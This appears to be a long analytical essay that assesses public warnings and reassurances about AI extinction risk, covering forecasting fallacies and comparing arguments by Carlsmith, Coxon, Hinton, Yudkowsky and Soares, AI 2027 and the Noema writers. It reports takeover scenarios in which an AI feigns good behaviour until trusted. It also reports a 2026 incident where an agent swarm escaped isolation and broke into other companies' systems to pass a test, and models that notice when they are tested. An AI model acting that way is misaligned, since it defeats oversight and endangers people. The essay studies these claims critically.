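Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether adding detail to a forecast makes it seem more likely. Their 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, were attending a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave an average chance of 0.47% that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second forecast can't be more likely than the first, because any year with both an invasion and a suspension is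 also a year with a suspension. Students made the same error when one group gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America, and another gave 3.1% to such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake.

The two psychologists called this mistake the conjunction fallacy when people make it with both options in front of them. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The added detail fits Linda, just as an invasion of Poland seems a good reason to break off relations, and people judge how well the detail fits instead of how probable the whole description is.

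The conjunction fallacy is weaker under some conditions. When people were asked which statement about Linda they would bet $10 on, 56% still chose the wrong one. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) also found, in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, that mild incentives significantly reduced the error. Asking for counts instead of percentages reduces it too. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is narrower, but 65% of students gave it the higher figure. When students were asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% did.

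So a listener might do well to think of 100 possible futures before hearing a story about one of them. A story in which an AI system copies itself to a rented data centre, bribes a laboratory technician and releases a virus will grip an audience more than "people lose control of AI somehow", though it is much less probable. Yudkowsky himself makes the general point in *Burdensome Details*, where he warns about futurists who tell plausible, detailed stories about the future. The fallacy can also make reassuring stories seem more probable than they are. "Early accidents will frighten governments, which will pass strict laws, which companies will obey" also requires several events to all happen.

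This isn't a reason to prefer vague warnings. Naming a step that the catastrophe requires doesn't make the catastrophe less likely, because a vague warning depends on the same step without stating it. The bribed technician, by contrast, is only an example, and the story could go on without him. A warner should say which details are necessary and which are examples, and give the probability of the outcome, not of the example.

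### When splitting a claim makes it look too unlikely

Carlsmith's method has the opposite weakness, because multiplying many cautious estimates can make a catastrophe look too unlikely. If a catastrophe needs ten steps, and each has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its overall chance is about 60%. But people hesitate to give estimates near 100%. Someone who puts each step at 80% will get about 11%, and a sceptic could lower the figure further by listing more steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

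A subtler error comes from failing to imagine the earlier steps properly. Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns what would happen in a world where AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage. In that world, companies and governments have failed, probably several times, to act on smaller accidents, so someone living there would trust them less than most people do today. It's hard to imagine being in that position, and people who don't manage it will put the later probabilities too low.

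Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method. Yudkowsky had cited Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work as a bad example. Kaufman replies that he made each number conditional on the earlier steps, and that he could see only one serious route to revival. He agrees that it is hard to react to imagined surprises as strongly as to real ones. But he says businesses are much better at predicting how many website visitors will buy something when they estimate each stage than when they guess the total. He is right about businesses, but they can count how many visitors reach each stage, and nobody has counts like that for Carlsmith's premises.

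Carlsmith had anticipated the problem. He replied in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that assessing a claim without splitting it into premises can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He also redid his calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The match is less reassuring than it looks, because he had tried to keep his answers consistent.

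An estimate can also depend on whether the writer lists the conditions for safety or the conditions for catastrophe. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith for asking how humanity might avoid a catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If lasting safety needs five things to go right, each with a 90% chance, humanity has only a 59% chance of reaching it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing many separate routes to the same result can inflate its probability. Ten independent routes to disaster at 5% each give a 40% chance that it happens. If the real figure for each is 1%, the total is under 10%.

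A speaker can guard against both errors by estimating the probability of the outcome directly, then in steps, and explaining any gap between the two answers. Few people who quote a p(doom) do this in public.

### Losing to a better chess player

Yudkowsky and others argue that nobody should expect a person warning about superintelligence to explain exactly how it would defeat humanity. They compare the problem to chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict a single move. If the beginner could predict the moves, he would be as good as the grandmaster.

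The comparison does show that it's unreasonable to demand that a speaker name the exact method an AI would use to cause human extinction. Being unable to name it doesn't refute the warning, though some people treat it as if it did.

But the beginner's confidence rests on countless games in which grandmasters have beaten beginners, and rating systems turn such records into fairly exact odds. The players also start with equal pieces, and each certainly wants the other to lose. Nobody has a record of games against a superintelligence, and the warner has to prove, among other things, that its goals would conflict with human survival. In Carlsmith's terms, the chess argument might support the fifth premise, which applies once a powerful system is already working against people, but it doesn't support the first four.

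Even there, the cleverer side doesn't always win. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw with a careful ten-year-old, and a grandmaster with only a king left can't checkmate anyone. Carlsmith notes that some science needs laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which take time however clever the scientist is. He is also wary of the popular argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. People also decide a good deal about how they build AI systems and what they let them do, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

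How far intelligence can make up for a bad starting position is an open question, so someone who relies on the chess argument should say what resources the AI system would begin with and how it would get more. Critics could then examine those claims, even if the warning doesn't name the winning move.

### Cowen asks for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen asked for something more demanding than a list of premises. In *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (April 2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he helps run, he described asking GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper in a top science journal that used a formal model to show that the risk from advanced AI is high. He took its answer to mean that there wasn't one. He had asked people who ought to know, with the same result, and none of the papers he had looked at himself came close to meeting that standard.

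Cowen found this strange. If the chance of catastrophe is 99%, or even 30%, he argued, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics, and people who believe the world is at stake should be obsessed with doing so. If a leading journal unfairly rejected a paper with such a model, they could publish it online with the referees' reports. He added that none of this means the claims about extreme risk are wrong.

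The demand for a model has merit because building one forces people to write down assumptions that an essay can leave out, and others can then change one assumption and see what happens. Carlsmith's calculation, which had been public for two years by then, does this only in part. It shows how the six judgements combine, but Carlsmith had to supply each of them himself.

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, one commenter asked what a model would have looked like ten million years ago, if someone had claimed that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight. There was no trend to extend, so anyone making the case would have had to speculate about weapons that didn't exist yet.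 The example shows that a danger can be real before anybody can model it. But the commenter chose a case knowing how it turned out, as Clarke and Eddy did with their disasters, so we can't infer from them how often this happens.

Another commenter suggested that mathematics could help with the narrower question of how much more capable a system becomes for each unit of effort it puts into improving itself. In the computer game Factorio, machines dig up ore that the player uses to build more machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover the ore. A compiler, which turns code into a working program, can also compile its own code. It may get slightly better each time, but its improvement never accelerates. Both are technically self-improvement, so anyone whose warning relies on recursive self-improvement has to explain why AI research is more like the game than the compiler.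 The commenter offered $300 for an explicit model of this.

One person built a simple simulation in which AI systems become better aligned for a while, until their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them, and then alignment drops sharply. The builder reports that Cowen thought it was cool but not actual evidence. Cowen seems right, because the results of such a simulation can only reflect what its builder believed about deception and oversight. A much more elaborate simulation would have the same limitation unless its inputs had been measured.

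Some steps in a warning's argument may never fit into equations. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but nobody has a reliable formula for whether a government will start a nuclear war, and few people conclude that the risk is imaginary. Cowen's test is fair for technical steps, such as how fast AI research could speed up, but too strict for predictions about what presidents and chief executives will do. Sceptics wouldn't pass it either, since Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly publications that rigorously develop the case against existential risk from AI, though that case is common in newspapers.

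### Dates

A warning usually needs at least two dates, one for when someone will be able to build the dangerous system and one for when it will do the harm. Carlsmith uses 2070 for both, but only his first premise is about what people can build. A person who says "superintelligence by 2030" hasn't said that anyone will die by then, and a listener who confuses the two dates will mistakenly count the absence of deaths by 2030 as a failed prediction.

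Carlsmith picked 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether he was right. He notes that the main argument doesn't depend on that date. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* replaces 2070 with "the not-too-distant future", which is safer for the writer but makes the warning much harder to check.

The gap between the two dates can also make a warning harder to test. Carlsmith says a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years because open resistance isn't yet worth the risk of being caught. If so, a decade without disaster after such systems arrive would be weaker evidence against the warning than it seems. Carlsmith may be right, but a warner who makes this argument should offer another test. For instance, researchers might look for hidden goals in systems that behave well, and the warner could say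 in advance what it would mean if they found none.

A warning should also state its conditions. Carlsmith's 5% is unconditional, so it already allows for the possibility that nobody will be able to build such systems, or afford to, by 2070. If building them is possible and affordable by then, his estimates imply about 8%, which still allows for the possibility that nobody builds them. Jurkovic's forecast applies only if nobody slows AI development. If somebody does, the forecast has neither failed nor succeeded. A careless or dishonest forecaster could easily use such a condition to excuse a wrong forecast, since there will nearly always have been some law or delay to point to. So the forecaster should say beforehand how much of a slowdown would count.

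People also change their dates, and they should when they learn something. But a forecaster who is revising a forecast, rather than endlessly postponing it, becomes less confident when the predicted event doesn't happen on time. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2030, 30% for some later date and 20% for never. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, only the last two possibilities remain, still in a ratio of 30 to 20, so the chance that the catastrophe ever comes should fall from 80% to 60%. A forecaster who moves the date to 2035 and still says 80% has ignored the evidence, unless something else happened to raise the risk. Likewise, a sceptic who said that AI wouldn't be able to do some task before 2040, and then saw it do the task in 2026, has ignored the evidence if they remain exactly as confident about everything else.

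## How do actual warnings and reassurances meet that standard?

The best-known warning, and the shortest, is the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement from 2023. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't say how AI would cause extinction, when, or how likely it was, so nobody could check the claim.

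A sentence that hundreds of people will sign has to leave out whatever they disagree about. Someone who fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could sign it alongside someone who fears a rogue superintelligence, so a reader learns who is worried but not why.

The statement did not say how AI might cause extinction, and this soon caused confusion. That summer, in the Noema magazine essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took the statement to be about a superintelligence that turns on humanity, which they argued was extremely unlikely. They accepted that people could misuse ordinary AI in ways that cause mass death, so a signatory worried about bioterrorism could fairly say that they had answered a different warning.

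### Hinton on Newsnight

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, Geoffrey Hinton told Victoria Derbyshire, the presenter of the BBC's Newsnight, that Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable". She replied, "Wow. Oh my god," according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

Hinton had earlier given his own odds, roughly 10 to 20% within thirty years, as the commentator Andrew Doyle notes. The two answers don't quite match, because if the danger stayed constant, those odds would come to between about 3.5% and 7% per decade. One more question would have shown whether Hinton had become more worried, expected most of the danger to come early, or meant by "not unreasonable" only that a sensible person could think so.

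A broadcast interview gives the speaker only minutes, but the interviewer can at least ask how the catastrophe would happen. Prospect's writer complains that journalists have hardly questioned where such claims come from, and that is as much their failing as Hinton's. Asking how it would happen matters with Hinton because he has warned of more than one danger. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 interview for the worry that a rogue political actor might misuse AI. Evidence for that danger has little to do with whether AI would take over by itself, so a listener needs to know how much of his 10 to 20% estimate comes from each.

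### Coxon's thread and interviews

Coxon had more space. His warning began as a thread on X, much of which NDTV reprinted, and he added to it in interviews over the following days.

The most widely shared line in Coxon's thread was that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. This is a claim about what they believe, and it could be true even if AI is harmless. About AI itself, Coxon claimed that systems would soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire "real power and resources". He gave no probability and didn't explain why such a system would kill anyone. The closest he came to an explanation was asking other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, contains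 a full translation of the thread. The rest of the thread is about the companies' attitudes, the race between them and the prospects for an agreement.

Part of the thread was an appeal to colleagues, who already know the argument, so he had little reason to repeat it to them. But most people who saw the posts weren't AI researchers. Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* observed that much of what people wrote in the following week was about whether the odds were 10%, 3% or a coin toss. Nobody can judge such odds without some idea of how extinction would happen.

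In interviews, Coxon explained part of how he thinks AI could cause extinction. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He said the worst that present models can do is hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure, because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people. He fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. His concession about present models makes his warning easier to assess, because it rules out both treating every alarming thing a chatbot does as a sign of imminent extinction and dismissing the warning because today's models are clumsy.

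Self-improvement could explain how a system became powerful, but not why it would use that power against people. Hubinger's reply partly addresses this. He wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", a striking admission from the company's head of alignment science. Stanciuc (2026) picked it out in her summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Still, having no plan for making a system safe doesn't show that the system would be deadly. That takes a further argument about which goals training tends to produce.

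Coxon's dates are easy to mix up, because each belongs to a different event:

- By the end of 2027, things "could be out of control already", he told the Wall Street Journal, in many of the most aggressive scenarios.
- The next year or two is "crunch time for humanity", he told WIRED. He was quoting colleagues at Anthropic, who think AI companies will decide humanity's fate in that period.
- By the end of the decade, AI could kill everyone.
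- Hubinger's figure covers the next ten years, so it runs until September 2036.

Everybody being alive on 1 January 2028 would not prove Coxon wrong, because 2027 is not Coxon's date for extinction. The 2027 claim itself is hard to prove wrong, because it covers only the most aggressive scenarios, it uses the word "could", and "out of control" might mean anything from another break-in to a system that nobody can switch off.

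Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here", but his own estimate covers a period ending about six years after Coxon's date. A person could put the risk above 10% by 2036 and still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely. Combining the two posts would give a more than 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which neither man claimed.

Coxon could draw on his own work for evidence. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios that models now know when someone is testing them and take this into account. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use. He also said that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. So when he said that neither company "is acting responsibly", he was, at least for Anthropic, judging the decision to join the race rather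 than reporting misconduct he had witnessed, which makes "whistleblower" a slightly inaccurate label for him.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that should have isolated them, worked out how to coordinate, and broke into the systems of both Hugging Face and OpenAI. OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it, Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

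In the thread, Coxon called the incident a warning shot that had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. He also used it as evidence about how AI systems behave, saying that the agents had hacked another company "entirely of their own accord".

It is good evidence for one step in the argument, that capable agents will sometimes break the limits people set for them if doing so helps them reach a goal, and that the people in charge may not notice. A sceptic could have called that speculation before July.

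The incident doesn't show whether such a system would pursue anything beyond its task. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk describes the agents as looking for solutions and hints that would help them do well on a test. People gave them that test but didn't tell them to attack Hugging Face, so "of their own accord" is true of the method but much less true of the aim. The agents also didn't make themselves more intelligent or keep control of anything against people determined to take it back, both of which Coxon's path to extinction requires.

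Coxon's proposed remedy fits the mechanism he describes. He wrote that preventing a global race may require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". If the danger begins when systems get better at improving themselves, a ban on improvement would postpone it. The ban wouldn't stop a terrorist from using an existing model. If governments adopted the ban and nobody died, that wouldn't show whether Coxon had been right.

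### A book and a scenario

Yudkowsky and Soares had room for a full argument in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. They argue that companies train AI systems instead of designing them line by line, so nobody chooses the goals a system ends up with, and that a superintelligence would pursue those goals whether or not people survived. People who share this fear often cite the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything, including people, to make more of them.

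The book also has a long story about a fictional AI called Sable, which Yudkowsky and Soares present as an illustration, not a forecast. This is a sensible way to handle detail, since readers know the argument doesn't depend on the specifics of the story.

Their title is harder to defend. It gives no date, so it can be tested only when somebody builds a superintelligence, and if they are right, nobody will survive to confirm it. It is also close to a claim of certainty. To support "everyone dies", they have to show both how a superintelligence could kill people and that every attempt to prevent it would fail.

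Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of their company Mechanize, complain that people who fear AI have no standard argument and no single text that a critic could answer. When the essay was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who accept only empirical evidence. The commenter is right that reasoning can support a warning before any data exist, but parts of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book can be tested now. If researchers kept finding that trained systems had the goals their makers intended, even when the systems did not detect that they were being observed, that would count against the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares would strengthen their case by saying how much.

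"AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives the fullest causal path of the five. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote it. It tells a story, with dates, in which companies automate AI research and reach superintelligence. The story then splits into a "slowdown" ending, in which humanity survives, and a "race" ending, which Pinker (2026) quotes at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* In the "race" ending, a superintelligence behaves well until people believe they have solved alignment. It brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently, sets them off with a chemical spray, and hunts down the survivors with drones.

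Unlike the other four warnings, a story like this makes every step visible. But it can't show how likely each step is, and the forecasts are in separate supplements that fewer people read. The spray and the drones are only examples, so showing that the spray wouldn't work doesn't refute the warning.

The title has caused a misunderstanding too. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, wrote in November 2026 that Alexander had given no dates for extinction, but that the scenario's most likely year, 2027, was about six weeks away. But in the passage Pinker had just quoted, people die in 2030. In the story, 2027 is when AI systems become superhuman, though the authors' median dates for that were somewhat later.

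### AI needs people, for now

In their Noema essay, Richards and colleagues support their reassurance with a mechanism. They say that one species has driven another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting, and by changing the climate or habitat, and they argue that none of these applies to AI as it stands. People supply AI systems with electricity, chips and networks, and a superintelligence would presumably see that it needs people as people need the plants that make oxygen. It could manage without people only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and people could stop and reconsider at each major step.

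This reassurance meets the six-part standard better than most of the warnings do. It describes a definite outcome and the stages leading to it. The writers also say what would change their minds. A fully automated economy would give a superintelligence a possible reason to kill people, and governments building autonomous weapons of mass destruction should cause alarm. The timeline is vague, because the necessary technology is said to be unlikely to exist "for the foreseeable future", which could mean five years or fifty.

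The comparison with plants is weaker than it looks, because people depend on plants and still cut down forests. A system that needed human labour would have a reason to keep some people alive and working, but no obvious reason to leave them in charge. Permanent loss of human control is also an existential catastrophe.

The need for people could also end. In "AI 2027" the superintelligence builds its factories first and kills people afterwards, so Alexander and his co-authors had in effect accepted the point about dependence. They disagree with Richards and colleagues about how soon machines could do all the physical work. An outsider can track this from year to year by checking how much of the work in a chip factory, mine or power station still needs people.

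Richards and colleagues also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere, which probably helped cause a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, including many more intelligent than plants. This is a good argument against the view that intelligence alone decides which species wipe out others. But it is also an example of one form of life destroying others without meaning to, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

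Their last argument, about priorities, is that the warning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so extinction would outrank every other problem. The comparison works against someone who argues that way, but not against Hubinger, who thinks the chance is above 10%. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely but don't give a number, so readers can't tell how far their estimate is from Hubinger's.

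### Three popular arguments in premises

Swoboda and colleagues rewrote three common arguments against worrying about extinction as numbered premises so they could test each premise separately. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

The reasoning in the Noema essay has been called the **Checkpoints for Intervention Argument**. According to this argument, a dangerous superintelligence can arise only if people build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it reach terrible weapons and fail to switch it off. People can intervene at each point, so they can prevent the disaster. Pinker gave the shortest version in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where his advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked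 whether, if an AI tried to wipe people out, they wouldn't notice and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before and those after someone builds a superintelligence. The later ones don't reassure them, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into weapons facilities and leave copies of itself in many places. They find the earlier ones more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and then agree to stop. Models have developed abilities that their makers didn't predict, tools for looking inside them can mislead, and no leading company joined the pause in 2023.

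Their answer about the later checkpoints relies heavily on the definition of a superintelligence. They infer from that definition that a superintelligence would probably get around whatever people did. This inference has the same weakness as the chess argument, because winning also depends on what each side starts with.

Their point about the earlier checkpoint relies on what companies have done, and there is now more evidence. Singal reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI announced it wouldn't release its latest model because of safety concerns. So a leading company did stop at a checkpoint. But it had already built the model, and keeping a product off the market is much easier than getting every developer in the world to stop building.

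According to the **Argument from Human Frailty**, AI is an existential danger only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed or believing the hype. Since society already has good reasons to curb those failings, the argument goes, it needn't spend much on studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues argue that this reasoning depends on what counts as a failing. Research teams could each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous when combined. If that counts as frailty too, then every technological disaster involves frailty, and the claim is no help in deciding what to do. To learn which failings matter most, people might also have to study the very scenarios they would neglect if they accepted the argument. These objections seem right, and they apply to anyone who says the real problem is people and not AI.

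They break the Distraction Argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk: it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, turns corporate talk towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the argument would suggest. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but grant that some distraction is possible.

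That evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, before the evening news covered the risk of extinction from AI. A narrower version of the argument also still holds. Richards and colleagues note that limiting the open publication of AI models might make a rogue system less likely, but could also get in the way of rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Lawmakers would then have to choose between these goals, however much attention they could give to both.

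### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". They argued in writing instead, which is better for readers who want to compare their claims.

Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's general objection, that the case for AI doom is a chain of abstract reasoning that takes in "one dubious assumption after another". That is a fair complaint about any warning that leaves its steps unexamined. In the open letter he called most of the scenarios "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximiser. One reason he gave, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese news report on the letter, was that it confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate. The report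 adds that the thought experiment assumes a system would pursue one goal fanatically.

Pinker takes AI risks such as bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained agents seriously, and his answer to them is careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. He also concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. Safety engineering protects people only if companies do it, so the second concession means his reassurance depends on somebody making reckless companies behave differently.

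Alexander's reply on his blog first took up Pinker's claim that intelligence isn't a single quantity that someone can extrapolate from animals through humans to superintelligence. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn many facts about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again, and that at some point AI will pass humans. He cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the differences between AI systems' scores on a wide range of tests. He also mentioned a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines can never be larger than humans because "large" could mean tall, heavy or wide, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

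The joke's serious point is that a word can be vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones. The 80% figure is evidence that different abilities tend to rise together, but it doesn't show how far they will rise. Alexander says nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to level off just below human ability. That seems true, but it doesn't establish when AI will reach human ability.

The cruise ship example doesn't address Pinker's point about experiments. A brilliant system could still need months in a laboratory to find out whether a virus spreads. This affects the later steps of a takeover, where Pinker's objection is strongest. A machine more intelligent than people also doesn't have to be hostile to them. Even if Alexander is completely right about intelligence, he has shown only that people can probably build a dangerous system, which is roughly Carlsmith's first premise. He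 would need other arguments for the remaining five.

### Engineering failures and made-up risks

Yann LeCun thinks the recent break-ins were engineering failures. He has also long argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, which machines didn't go through. The July agents fit that view, since they seem to have been pursuing a good test result, not power. But misalignment is also an engineering failure. LeCun and Hinton disagree about whether people will find and correct such faults while they still can. For others to check his argument, LeCun would need to say how quickly he expects people to correct them, and how many repeats in more capable systems would make him doubt that they will.

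Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, told Mounk that AI extinction is "a made-up risk" which people believe in because of films and science fiction. Coxon made this charge easier to make when he said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*, as CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) reported. But a fear that comes from films can still be justified. Kaplan also equated the risk with that of aliens landing tomorrow, but several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence, while nobody is trying to bring aliens here.

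Some reassurances offer as little reasoning as the 2023 statement. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the newspaper El País in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Swoboda and colleagues quote her remark, which concerns the most disputed step in the argument. She was speaking in an interview and may have had reasons she had no time to give, and the same allowance applies to Hinton.

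The table compares the five warnings with the Noema essay, the reassurance that sets out its steps most fully.

| | Outcome | Mechanism | Causal path | Timeline | Evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | Extinction | None | None | None | None | Nothing stated |
| Hinton's odds | Extinction | The figure alone doesn't include one | None with the figure | Thirty years, later ten | None with the figure | Nothing stated |
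| Coxon, with Hubinger's reply | Everyone dies | Self-improvement beyond human supervision, with alignment unsolved | Clearer up to loss of control than after it | 2027 for loss of control, 2030 or 2036 for extinction | The break-in, and models that notice tests | Nothing in the thread |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | Goals that nobody chose | Argued in general, illustrated by a story | None | Mostly reasoning and analogy | Some steps are testable, the title isn't |
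| "AI 2027" | Extinction in one of two endings | Takeover by a misaligned system | Complete, as a story | Superhuman AI in 2027, extinction in 2030 | Forecasts in supplements | Its dated steps fail to happen |
| Richards and colleagues | No extinction by a rogue AI | AI depends on people | A series of checkpoints | "Foreseeable future" | Past extinctions, slow robotics | A fully automated economy |

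## Are the warners sincere, and what would that prove?

Many people dismiss a warning before comparing mechanisms and dates because they assume the speaker is selling something. Coxon anticipated this in his resignation thread, which Indulgexpress quotes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He said that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives tone it down for the press but admit to it in private. An insincere speaker would say the same, so his denial is weaker evidence of sincerity than what people did and when they did it.

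### Four accusations

"Grift" covers at least four accusations, and some of them don't require anyone to be lying.

One accusation against the warners is that their warnings advertise the product. Techdirt's 2023 essay *The AI Doomers' Playbook* accuses Sam Altman of this: "The paranoia is the marketing." Its reasoning comes from an older argument that people who feared Facebook's advertisements could swing any election were unintentionally telling advertisers that the advertisements worked.

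Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in the magazine Undark that extinction talk distracts from present harms. He thought companies would have to spend real money to fix biased systems, surveillance and energy use, but could respond to the risk of extinction with some vague white papers, a few workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. He called doomsaying "great marketing". Yet he knows many of the people who signed the 2023 statement and thinks most of them are genuinely concerned.

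Another suspected motive is regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Hindustan Times' profile of Coxon, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, reported that some AI enthusiasts saw his resignation as part of a coordinated plot to bring in global regulations that favour the biggest companies. Jensen Huang, who then ran the chip maker Nvidia, said more vaguely that technology leaders who ask for regulation could have "ulterior reasons", according to Eastern Eye's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says there is a zero per cent chance*.

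The last accusation is that the warners are after personal fame and income. A Techdirt essay criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and the technology critic Tristan Harris more harshly than Altman, arguing that panic is all they sell, while Altman at least has another product.

### What the accusations predict

If warnings about extinction helped sell AI, the heads of the companies that profit most from it should often give them. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked this in late 2024 for The Obsolete Newsletter and found that, of the people then running the biggest technology companies, only Elon Musk had explicitly said that AI could end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting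 in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that Facebook's AI would do harm, so at least one executive thought such warnings were bad for business.

That doesn't rule out a commercial motive at smaller companies. Microsoft already had customers, whereas a new laboratory needs investors and staff and might gain more from a frightening story. A reader of Lovely's article suggested that Altman had played up extinction while OpenAI needed support and played it down once safety got in the way of profit. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity in 2015, said in November 2023 that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and left extinction out of a long essay on AI's future in 2024. These dates fit the reader's suggestion, but they would also fit if Altman had sincerely become less worried. Lovely largely accepted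 that the reader could be right, though he guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015.

The distraction charge predicts that executives will change the subject to extinction when politicians ask about present harms. Altman did roughly the opposite before Congress in 2023. He listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, and didn't mention extinction, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on their book's website. (Whether audiences lose interest in present harms is a different question from whether anyone wants them to.)

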